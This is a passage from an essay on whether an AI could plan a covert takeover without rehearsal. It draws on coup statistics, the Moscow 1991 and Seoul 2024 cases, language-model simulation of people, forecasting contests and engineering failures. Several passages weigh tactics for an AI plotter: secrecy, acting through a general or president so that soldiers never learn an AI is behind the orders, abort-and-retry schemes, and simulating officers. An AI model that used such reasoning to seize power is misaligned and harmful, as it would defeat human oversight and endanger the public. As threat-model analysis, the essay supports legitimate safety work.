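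Imagine a baker who sees the price of bread rise. Either people want more bread, which makes it worth baking more, or all prices are rising, which leaves her no better off. She can't tell which at first, so she assumes it is partly the former and bakes somewhat more. In Lucas's model, producers across the economy do the same, and

extra output = *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where *b* measures how strongly they respond. If they expect 2% inflation and get 5%, output rises. If the government then holds inflation at 5%, they come to expect it and the extra output disappears. An economist with data only from the earlier period would have found a dependable relationship and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

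The Lucas critique is that people's decisions depend on what they expect, so a new policy can change how they decide. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few months well, but argued that this was no evidence that they could simulate a new policy correctly. An AI might likewise predict people's ordinary behaviour well and still be badly wrong about how they would behave during a takeover.

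Secrecy helps the planner for a while, because people who don't know about a plan have no reason to behave differently and the old data remain a good guide. But a plan to take power has to become visible at some point, and Lucas thought outsiders could predict people's responses only when both shared a common view of what was going on. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people adjust in unsystematic ways that economists can't forecast. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence", which a covert planner can't do.

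Lucas showed that such relationships can change, but not that they always change quickly or by much. He expected most adjustments to be slow, although he thought a tax increase that people knew was temporary would alter their spending at once. Some Keynesian economists later disputed that changed expectations explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Old habits might last long enough for a plotter who needed them only until the next morning.

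### Forecasts that change what they predict

A navigation app that forecasts a long delay on one road sends drivers to other roads, which shortens the delay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a general theory of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. It measures a model by its *performative risk*, which is its average error on the data that appear once people respond to the model, rather than on its training data.

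They address the problem with *repeated risk minimisation*. Developers release a model, observe how people respond, retrain it on the new data and release it again. If the process settles, the model is *performatively stable*, meaning it fits the behaviour it causes, so retraining would no longer change it.

Suppose the delay on a road is 20 minutes when the app forecasts 20. For each minute the forecast is above 20, enough drivers avoid the road to cut the actual delay by half a minute, and for each minute it is below 20, enough extra drivers arrive to add half a minute. Each day the app uses the previous day's delay as its forecast. The table compares these drivers with others who react three times as strongly.

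| Day | Forecast, mild reaction | Actual delay | Forecast, strong reaction | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 14 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 19.5 | 29 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 6.5 | 40.3 |

The forecast closes in on 20 when the reaction is mild, but when it is strong, each correction makes the next error larger. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's behaviour changes only weakly when the model changes, and if the measure of error is smooth and *strongly convex* (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

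Each round of retraining is a live trial, so a planner with a single attempt would get only the result in the first row of the table. But a planner who already knew the drivers' rule could work out the 20-minute answer without any trials. An app's developers could learn that rule from other roads, while an AI planning a takeover would have to infer an equivalent rule from situations that only partly resemble a takeover, using whatever models of people it had.

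The planner can also influence how predictable people are to some extent. According to *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), the best possible model can have a lower error than a stable one, for example by making forecasts that push people into behaviour that is easier to predict. A fire alarm makes it much easier to guess where everyone in a building will go next.

### How often coups succeed

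Coups are probably the closest historical parallel to a covert AI takeover. A small group prepares in private, can't openly rehearse the seizure of power, and usually gets one attempt.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader, and counts it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 33% in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, to 56% in Asia.

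Later versions of Powell and Thyne's data give similar results. *coups and regimes*, an online text that uses the dataset, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne's project provisionally added an attempt made in Niger that day and said that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise the data.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers a wider range of events and also lists conspiracies that never became attempts.

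| Count | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950 to 2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

Even the 41% figure is uncertain, because nobody can count the conspiracies that dissolved undetected and some of the listed ones may never have existed. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

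Another reason not to read 50% as the chance that an arbitrary plot would work is that plotters are selective. As *coups and regimes* points out, they act only when they have some assurance of success, because a failed coup can lead to prison, exile or death. The attempts in the data therefore looked promising to people who knew the country and its army well, yet half of them failed.

On the other hand, plotters may be getting better at coups, or choosing weaker governments. In Powell and Thyne's original data, 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded. According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, soldiers have taken power in 11 African countries since 2020. In late 2025 they deposed elected governments in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar, while an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened.

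Few coups are first attempts in the full sense. The 457 attempts average almost five per country that had any, so many plotters could study earlier attempts in their own country, including the failures. Seven days is also a low bar for success, because holding the presidential palace for a week shows that the seizure worked but not that the new government will last.

### Why officers watch one another

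In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is better understood as a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what most others do, than as a battle or an election. An officer who picks the losing side may face a firing squad, so each officer tries to guess which side the others will choose.

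*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They cared about their own survival and their responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody. Niger's coup of July 2023 fits this account. The presidential guard detained the president, and the next day the army's leaders backed the guard, saying they wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation.

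Coordination games are hard to predict even for someone who knows the players well. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 about a crowd that might riot. Applied to a coup, the example has 100 officers who each join once enough others have. One joins unprompted, the next joins after seeing one other join, the next after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each officer who joins triggers the next, until all 100 have joined.

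Now suppose that the officer who needed to see one other join actually needs to see two. The first officer joins, nobody follows, and the coup ends with a single rebel. A simulator that was slightly wrong about one person in a hundred would have predicted complete success.

A plotter who recruits many early supporters can misjudge one officer and still succeed. But recruiting them means telling more people about the plot, and any of them may reveal it.

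Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. In the plot of July 1944, both the conspirators and their enemies believed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, and support collapsed once people heard he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, senior officers at first seemed divided about a rebellion by junior officers. Then the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to put it down. Both examples fit a coordination game, since officers used Hitler's survival or the emperor's order to guess what others would do. They also show that a forecaster would need to know what people believe as well as what forces each side has.

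Lessons from past coups can also go out of date. Singh, whose data end in 2000, gives a large role to control of broadcasting. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers occupied television stations, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through a mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. A model fitted to twentieth-century coups would have had no data on any of this.

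### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in 1991 already ran most of its government. They included the vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB, the security service. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have given more power to the republics, including Russia, whose elected president was Boris Yeltsin.

The conspirators met their first refusal on the afternoon of 18 August, before the public knew anything. A delegation visited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea and asked him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused. The conspirators held him there without a telephone and had to tell the public that he was ill.

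At 6 a.m. on 19 August, state radio and television announced the emergency, and tank divisions drove into Moscow as ordered. Around 1 p.m. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament, declared the emergency committee's orders illegal and called for a general strike. At the committee's press conference at about 5 p.m., a reporter asked whether its members understood that they had carried out a coup, and viewers could see the vice-president's hands shaking. That evening state television, which the committee supposedly controlled, showed Yeltsin on the tank. A few tank crews moved to protect the parliament.

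By 20 August tens of thousands of people had surrounded the building, and the committee's officers planned an attack for about three the next morning. The head of the air force urged the defence minister to withdraw the troops. Officers in the KGB's elite Alpha unit, who would have led the attack, refused to take part. They expected the attack to kill many civilians. Some had also taken part in a deadly raid in Lithuania that January, which the leaders in Moscow then denied ordering, so they had reason to expect to be blamed again.

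Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles shortly after midnight, but the attack did not take place. On the morning of 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. Gorbachev was back in Moscow the next day, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Orbach, following Singh, says the committee had far more force than Yeltsin but lost because Yeltsin's side persuaded everyone that soldiers were deserting the committee. Its members became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off the attack. Most of the formal chain of command was on the committee's side. The Strategy Bridge calls the case a puzzle because all the high-level officers supported the coup, but "all" is too strong, given the air force chief's position.

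A forecast of the August 1991 coup attempt based on Soviet history would have been misleading. In October 1964 party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev while he was on holiday, and the public accepted it. By August 1991 Soviet citizens had had several years of freer speech, and Russians had elected Yeltsin only two months earlier. The army's command structure looked much the same as before, but its members expected different things of one another.

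### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024. Powell and Thyne's definition probably excludes this case because they don't count attempts by a leader to seize more power. The case is still informative because very few people knew of the plan beforehand and its success depended on how others reacted in the first few hours.

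| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law. A military decree soon bans all political activity, including meetings of the National Assembly. |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police begin blocking the Assembly's gates. Members hurry there, and some climb the fence. |
| 10:50 to 11:30 p.m. | Officers who control Seoul's restricted airspace hold back permission for special forces helicopters, because nobody will tell them what the flights are for. |
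| About 11:50 p.m. | The first helicopters land at the Assembly. |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the building. Staff block the way with furniture. |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, vote to end martial law. |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon lifts it. |

The constitution required Yoon to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could meet and vote. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring the members out. Kwak said he didn't obey because he thought the order was illegal and feared people would be hurt. Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, testified that he received similar instructions and told reinforcements to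 stop before they crossed the river to the Assembly.

The airspace officers may have had no political motive. They were following a procedure that required a reason for each flight, and nobody could give them one because the plan was secret. This probably delayed the soldiers by about forty minutes, and the vote took place little more than an hour after they landed. A simulation would probably have left out this delay.

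Older events also influenced what people did. In May 1980 soldiers enforcing martial law killed many civilians in Gwangju, and in the 1990s South Korean courts convicted the generals responsible. Officers in 2024 knew that obeying an unlawful order could end in prison, so anyone predicting their behavior from the army's in 1980 would have overestimated their obedience.

Soldiers and police in Moscow and Seoul obeyed most orders that resembled ordinary duties, such as driving somewhere, guarding a gate or boarding a helicopter. They refused, delayed or complied half-heartedly when they had to use force against a crowd or an elected parliament. A planner who relied on their long record of obedience would have wrongly expected them to carry out this decisive step too.

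Two famous failures don't show how often this happens. In many of the 227 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's data, soldiers did what the plotters wanted.

### American attempts to replace foreign governments

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) covers plots by outsiders with far more resources than most coup plotters. It counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Only 39% of the covert attempts, or about 25, replaced the leader, according to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book. Covert attempts succeeded most often against weak states that were democracies and American allies. The magazine War on the Rocks gives the examples of Italy and France, where the United States secretly supported parties that opposed the communists.

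Most of the operations also failed to stay secret, according to the publisher's summary of O'Rourke's book. But their planners could tolerate discovery much better than an AI could. O'Rourke argues in her reply that American leaders often expected a covert operation to fail and went ahead anyway because they had little to lose. Most of the losses from a failure fell on their local allies. Her 39% success rate therefore partly reflects low-stakes gambles, some of which a planner who needed to win would presumably have turned down.

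She blames the failures partly on poor intelligence and on foreign allies who exaggerated their support at home. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a thesis from the University of Chicago, adds that how government agencies planned the operations together also affected whether they succeeded. An AI might avoid rivalry between agencies and be better at checking an exile's claims. It would have more trouble doing without local allies, who have their own aims.

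Removing a leader often didn't bring the intended result either. O'Rourke found that the new governments were no less likely to enter a military dispute with the United States over the next ten years than governments the United States had left alone. Many of the new leaders had promised to serve American interests, but once in office they faced the same pressures as their predecessors and broke their promises.

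### What carries over to an AI

About half of all coups succeed, which suggests that the rehearsal dilemma does not make covert plans hopeless. Plotters succeed without a live trial of the whole plan because they know their own institutions, and because the people who might stop them are often slow, divided or unsure what is happening. Foreign governments are slow as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns American officials that they have little time to form a response and that much depends on the first hours.

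Much of what institutions do is also highly predictable. Offices pay salaries on fixed days, clerks process correctly completed forms, and officers pass on orders that look normal. An AI could study these routines in ordinary records and might not need to rehearse steps that depend on them. Granovetter's example is hard to predict because people decide what to do by watching one another, which clerks processing routine forms don't do.

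An AI might do worse than human plotters for several reasons. The plotters Powell and Thyne studied all belonged to the state they attacked, and many had years of personal authority over the soldiers they relied on. Officers often accept a coup because they expect to keep their jobs under the new government. They would have much less reason to accept one if they thought the new rulers might dispose of them, and their wish to avoid bloodshed could then lead them to resist the AI.

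A coup also changes the leadership of only one country. If an AI had to succeed in five countries, with independent, even odds in each, its chance of succeeding in all five would be about 3%. In practice the results wouldn't be independent. An alarm in one country would spread to the others, but a plan that confused one government might confuse them all.

An AI might do better in other respects. Copies of one system might not betray one another as human conspirators do, though this is uncertain. An AI could also act through a general or a president who already had authority, and soldiers might never learn that an AI was behind the orders. The record of human coups would then apply fairly directly, and the soldiers might still refuse the orders.

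The record would matter much less for an AI that had machines to do the work and so didn't need people to obey it. Alpha's officers could stop the attack in Moscow only because the committee had nobody else it could rely on to carry it out.

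## How well AI can simulate people

Coup plotters have to guess what their fellow officers will do, but an AI might be able to simulate those officers. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and researchers now use them in place of people in surveys and experiments. If such simulations were accurate enough, predicting how a government will react would become more like predicting how a rocket will fly, and premise 2, the claim that simulation can't replace live trials, would be much weaker.

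So far, models are fairly good at predicting the average answer of a large group but much worse at predicting one person's choice. Researchers have done little to check whether simulated groups behave like real ones. Testing how people would respond to an unprecedented event is even harder.

### Average answers

In the simplest method, a researcher gives the model a short profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, and asks it to answer questions as she would. Repeating this with profiles that together match a population produces a simulated opinion poll. To simulate an experiment, the researcher shows some of the simulated people one text and the rest another, then compares their answers.

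*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could simulate 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. *Nature* has since published the research, according to the economist Steve Bickley. In the published version, the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. But GPT-4 consistently predicted effects that were too large.

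Newer models still exaggerate experimental effects. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran five published experiments on 1,052 Americans and on simulations of the same people. In a revised version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best simulations ranked the five effects almost correctly but typically made them about five times too large. In one experiment, the real participants showed practically no effect, but simulations based on demographic profiles showed a clear positive effect and those based on survey answers showed a clear negative one.

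A planner could use such a simulator to choose the most persuasive of ten messages, but not to learn whether that message would persuade enough people. Dividing every prediction by five would help only if predictions were exaggerated by the same factor in new situations.

The errors are smaller for ordinary opinion questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures them by total variation distance, which is also the measure used in the limits on how wrong a prediction about a whole plan can be. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 3.3 percentage points after seeing a few examples. If every step of a 20-step plan had an error that large, the prediction for the whole plan could be off by up to 49 points under the tighter limit.

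Much of this accuracy comes from the tendency of groups within a country to answer alike. On another set of questions, a model built for the purpose was off by 4.5 points, while a guess that every group answers like the country as a whole was off by only 5.6.

### One person's answers

A plan may depend on what a particular general will do, and the average opinion of generals won't reveal that. A *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a specific real person, using detailed information about them.

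The best-known result dates from 2024, when Park and colleagues built simulations of people from two-hour voice interviews conducted by an AI. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and similar subjects, twice, two weeks apart. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

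The revised paper makes it easier to see what such a figure means:

| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers it gets right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

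Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% of people's own consistency (59.3 ÷ 79.5), so a score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. With an interview alone, the revised simulations reach 87%. The two versions may not be exactly comparable, but this suggests that two years of better models added little. Adding the survey answers raises the score to 92%, a real improvement. People also changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so even a perfect record of someone's opinions would soon be partly wrong.

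*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. People who had each answered more than 500 questions took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and their digital twins answered the same new questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

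For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers. The average was only about 0.20. Twins can be accurate on average even when this correlation is low. If 95 of 100 officers would obey an order, a simulator that predicts that all of them will obey is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't identify the five who would refuse.

The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their mean answer typically missed the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. Someone planning a covert takeover couldn't survey a few people instead, as a market researcher easily could, because asking colonels how they would respond to a takeover could expose the plan.

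The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues answers part of this criticism. Peng and colleagues had found that twins resembled a generic person more than the individual they were meant to copy. In the revision, simulations using Claude Opus 5.5 and both kinds of information matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time on a survey of attitudes. The improvement did not carry over to decisions about money.

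Participants had also played five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations given the most information about each person missed that person's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for every person missed by 0.28, and when people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people chose what would earn them the most money more often than real people did, and extra information about each person didn't fix this.

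The games are probably a better guide to a takeover than the survey, because the players had something to lose. In Moscow and Seoul, some officers refused orders partly because they expected civilians to die. A simulator that exaggerates self-interest might miss such refusals, although nobody has tested one on soldiers.

### Groups

Even a good model of each person might not show what they would do together. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park and another group of colleagues, described a simulated town called Smallville. Its inhabitants were language models with a memory and daily plans, and they could spread news, form relationships and coordinate with one another. The researchers interviewed these characters, asking for instance what they would do if their breakfast were burning. One hundred people then compared the answers from four versions of the software with answers that a human had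 written. This tested whether the characters were believable, but it couldn't test whether they were accurate, because there was no real town to compare them with.

Simulations have since become much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* lists studies of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents, of ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy, and of countries' diplomatic positions. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated personas. Its checks include predicting survey answers that the model hasn't seen and comparing the personas' ratings with human ones. These checks are useful, but they test individual answers, and a simulation of a crowd can be inaccurate even when it gets nearly every individual right.

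Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. In Park and colleagues' best simulations, survey answers had 87% of the spread found among real people, compared with 70% in simulations that used only demographic profiles. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents in long simulations may drift towards uniform behaviour.

A simulator that understates how much people differ can fail to predict a coup. Suppose Granovetter's 100 officers would all join a coup one after another, starting with one who is willing to act alone. If a simulator gets the average officer right but shrinks the differences between officers to 87% of their true size, the most willing officer waits for more than six others to join. Nobody moves first, so the simulated coup never starts.

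An error of this kind could make an AI abandon a plan that would have worked, or overlook the few people who would be first to resist. A designer who knew about the problem could make the simulated officers more varied, but would need to know how much real officers differ from one another.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting contests test AI on what real people and institutions go on to do. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Both teams answer the same questions about politics, business, science and other subjects, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

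| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have won every contest in the table, but their last two leads were too small to rule out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

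In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots compete with hundreds of humans. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. The questions covered about four months and topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

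The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a bolder claim in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how the same people would do on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing newer models with this 2024 baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

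Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Among those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it. Forecasters may therefore score well on these questions in large part by staying close to the market price.

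Together, the contests suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as very good human forecasters over a few months. That is much better than in 2025 and would help a planner predict an election or the date of a new law. It doesn't show that an AI could make those predictions with near-certainty, because even the best humans can't.

### Reactions to one's own secret act

Forecasts of public events are easy to check because the outcome becomes known whatever the forecaster does. Metaculus scored 297 questions in the spring of 2026. With that many results, a forecaster can check whether events it called 90% likely happened nine times in ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that ForecastBench only includes questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have read the answers during training.

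A planner has to ask conditional questions, such as whether a general would obey a certain order if he received it. Nobody can score the answer unless the general receives the order. If each question's condition had a 1% chance of occurring, a forecaster would need about 2,900 questions to get 29 that it could score. An AI could score its forecast of how people would respond to the first move of a takeover only after making that move, when it would be too late to correct the forecast.

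Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Past cases in which the condition did occur can mislead forecasters about its effects. In an example from *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues after it. A forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy after a Democratic victory even though the victory didn't cause it. Similarly, coup plotters choose when to act, so records of past coups may overstate how readily soldiers would obey an AI that acted at some other time.

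The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI can predict the effects of an action. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, which a planner could not do with a real country.

Companies that build AI forecasters also practise on past events, giving a model only the information available at the time. An AI could do this with coups, power cuts and other surprises, and learn in private how officials tend to react, so a planner would have some relevant evidence. But the method only works if the model hasn't read how the event ended. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* warns that simulated people may replay real events from the training data. A model that has read about Seoul in December 2024 could predict the officers' behaviour perfectly without understanding why they held back.

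People's reaction to an AI takeover would also depend on what they thought AI could do, which forecasters have a poor record of predicting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous questions in mathematics) that year. The essay counts this forecast among their failures. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which gives a planner little to start from when nothing similar has happened.

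## Testing the parts and correcting during execution

A planner who can't predict how people will react to a plan may still be able to adjust it as they react. Most ordinary projects work this way. A removal firm doesn't rehearse a whole house move, but it has carried furniture hundreds of times, and if the sofa won't fit through the door, the movers find another way in.

Even if no simulation of the whole plan were accurate, an AI might succeed by using parts it had already tried in ordinary work and making corrections along the way. This is probably the best reply to premise 2, the claim that simulation can't replace live trials for a takeover. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* calls an attempt a *first* try to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and a *critical* try if failure would be unacceptable. Practising the parts makes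 a plan less of a first try, and being able to correct it makes it less critical.

### Feedback, margin, redundancy and abort options

A *fixed plan* sets every action in advance. A plan with *feedback* lets the planner see the results of earlier actions before choosing later ones. In Heninger's pinball calculation, an error the width of an atom ruins the prediction after twelve bounces. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce at a time.

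The corrections have to come quickly enough. Another commenter on the essay, borrowing from control theory (the study of how to keep machines on course), says that a system is lost when it drifts faster than its controller can bring it back. Suppose a plan's error doubles every hour and each correction removes 60% of it. With hourly corrections, the error shrinks by a fifth each hour (2 × 0.4 = 0.8) and is about a tenth of its original size after ten hours. If corrections come only every two hours, the error grows by 60% over each two-hour period (4 × 0.4 = 1.6) and is more than ten times its original size after ten hours.

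Engineers also use protections that don't depend on spotting the error in time. One is *margin*, such as the spare height that let Curiosity survive a late parachute. Another is *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to do the same job in case one fails. A third is an *abort option*, a way to stop partway and return to safety, as when a pilot gives up a landing and circles round to try again.

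An abort option could greatly improve a plotter's chances. Suppose a plan works half the time, but the plotter can recognise and quietly abandon 80% of the attempts that would have failed. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of success, a 40% chance of a harmless stop and a 10% chance of disaster. If the plotter can try again under the same conditions after each harmless stop, the chance of eventual success is about 83%.

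Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much this helps. One argued that an attempt you can abort isn't critical. Another thought such an attempt might still count as practice for the critical one, but only if the two were similar enough. In a coup they may not be, because plotters who call it off the night before learn which recruits turned up, but nothing about how the rest of the army would have reacted.

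### What one retry is worth

If a step works 90% of the time and the planner can retry it once with the same chance of success, at least one try will work 99% of the time. A plan with 20 such steps works 82% of the time, compared with 12% without retries.

For a retry to help this much, the first failure has to be visible, so that the planner knows to try again. It has to be harmless, so that the rest of the plan survives it. And it has to be independent of the second try, so that whatever caused the first failure doesn't cause another. In general, the reliability of a step with one retry is

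*p* + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *h* × *q*

where *p* is the chance that the first try works, *v* the chance that the planner notices a failure in time, *h* the chance that the failure does no lasting harm, and *q* the chance that the retry works. The table weakens each condition in turn:

| Conditions | One step works | All 20 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90% | 12% |
| One retry, all conditions met | 99% | 82% |
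| The retry works only half the time | 95% | 36% |
| The planner notices only half the failures | 94.5% | 32% |
| Half the failures ruin the plan | 94.5% | 32% |
| All three problems together | 91.3% | 16% |

When all three problems are present, retries add almost nothing. Computers come close to the ideal conditions, because a program that fails to send a file usually gets an error message and can send it again. People are much further from those conditions. An officer may accept an order and then do nothing, so the planner doesn't find out until it is too late. An official who refuses a strange request may report it, and will probably refuse it again the next day.

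The formula also leaves out false alarms. A planner who wrongly thinks that something has gone wrong can do damage by correcting it.

### Ariane 5 and parts that worked before

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance units, which measure how the rocket is moving and which way it is pointing, were almost the same as those that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one unprotected calculation in the units' software.

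The calculation converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with an upper limit. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three either couldn't get too large or had a wide margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number went over the limit.

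The rocket carried a backup guidance unit, but it ran the same software as the active unit. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The designers had planned for random equipment faults, which rarely affect two units at once.

The active unit then sent an error report, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The feedback system had steered the rocket correctly until then, but now it swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. Within about two seconds, the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

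The faulty calculation that helped destroy Ariane 5 did nothing useful after liftoff. It belonged to a function that made launches of earlier Ariane rockets easier to retry, by letting crews restart a countdown quickly after a late stop. Crews had done this once, in 1989. The programme kept the function mainly so that Ariane 5 would have the same software as the earlier rockets.

The supplier had tested the guidance units rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers had also simulated many complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but used software to imitate the guidance units. According to the European Space Agency's summary *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme's tests and reviews led to thousands of corrections, but the tests weren't representative enough to reveal this fault.

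The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The accident is evidence that a part's success elsewhere isn't enough reason to trust it, and that a good simulation of the whole system can catch faults that tests of the parts miss. ESA promised to use real equipment in its system tests wherever possible. An AI could follow the same rule by running its own software inside a simulated takeover, but it couldn't include the real officials and soldiers.

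### How a repair ended the Viking 1 mission

NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission, and it was still sending pictures and weather reports in 1982. By then its batteries were wearing out. Engineers couldn't replace them, but they could change the lander's software by radio.

On 19 November 1982 the engineers sent the lander instructions to discharge its batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. The new instructions overwrote the settings that kept its main antenna pointing at Earth, and nobody heard from the lander again (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

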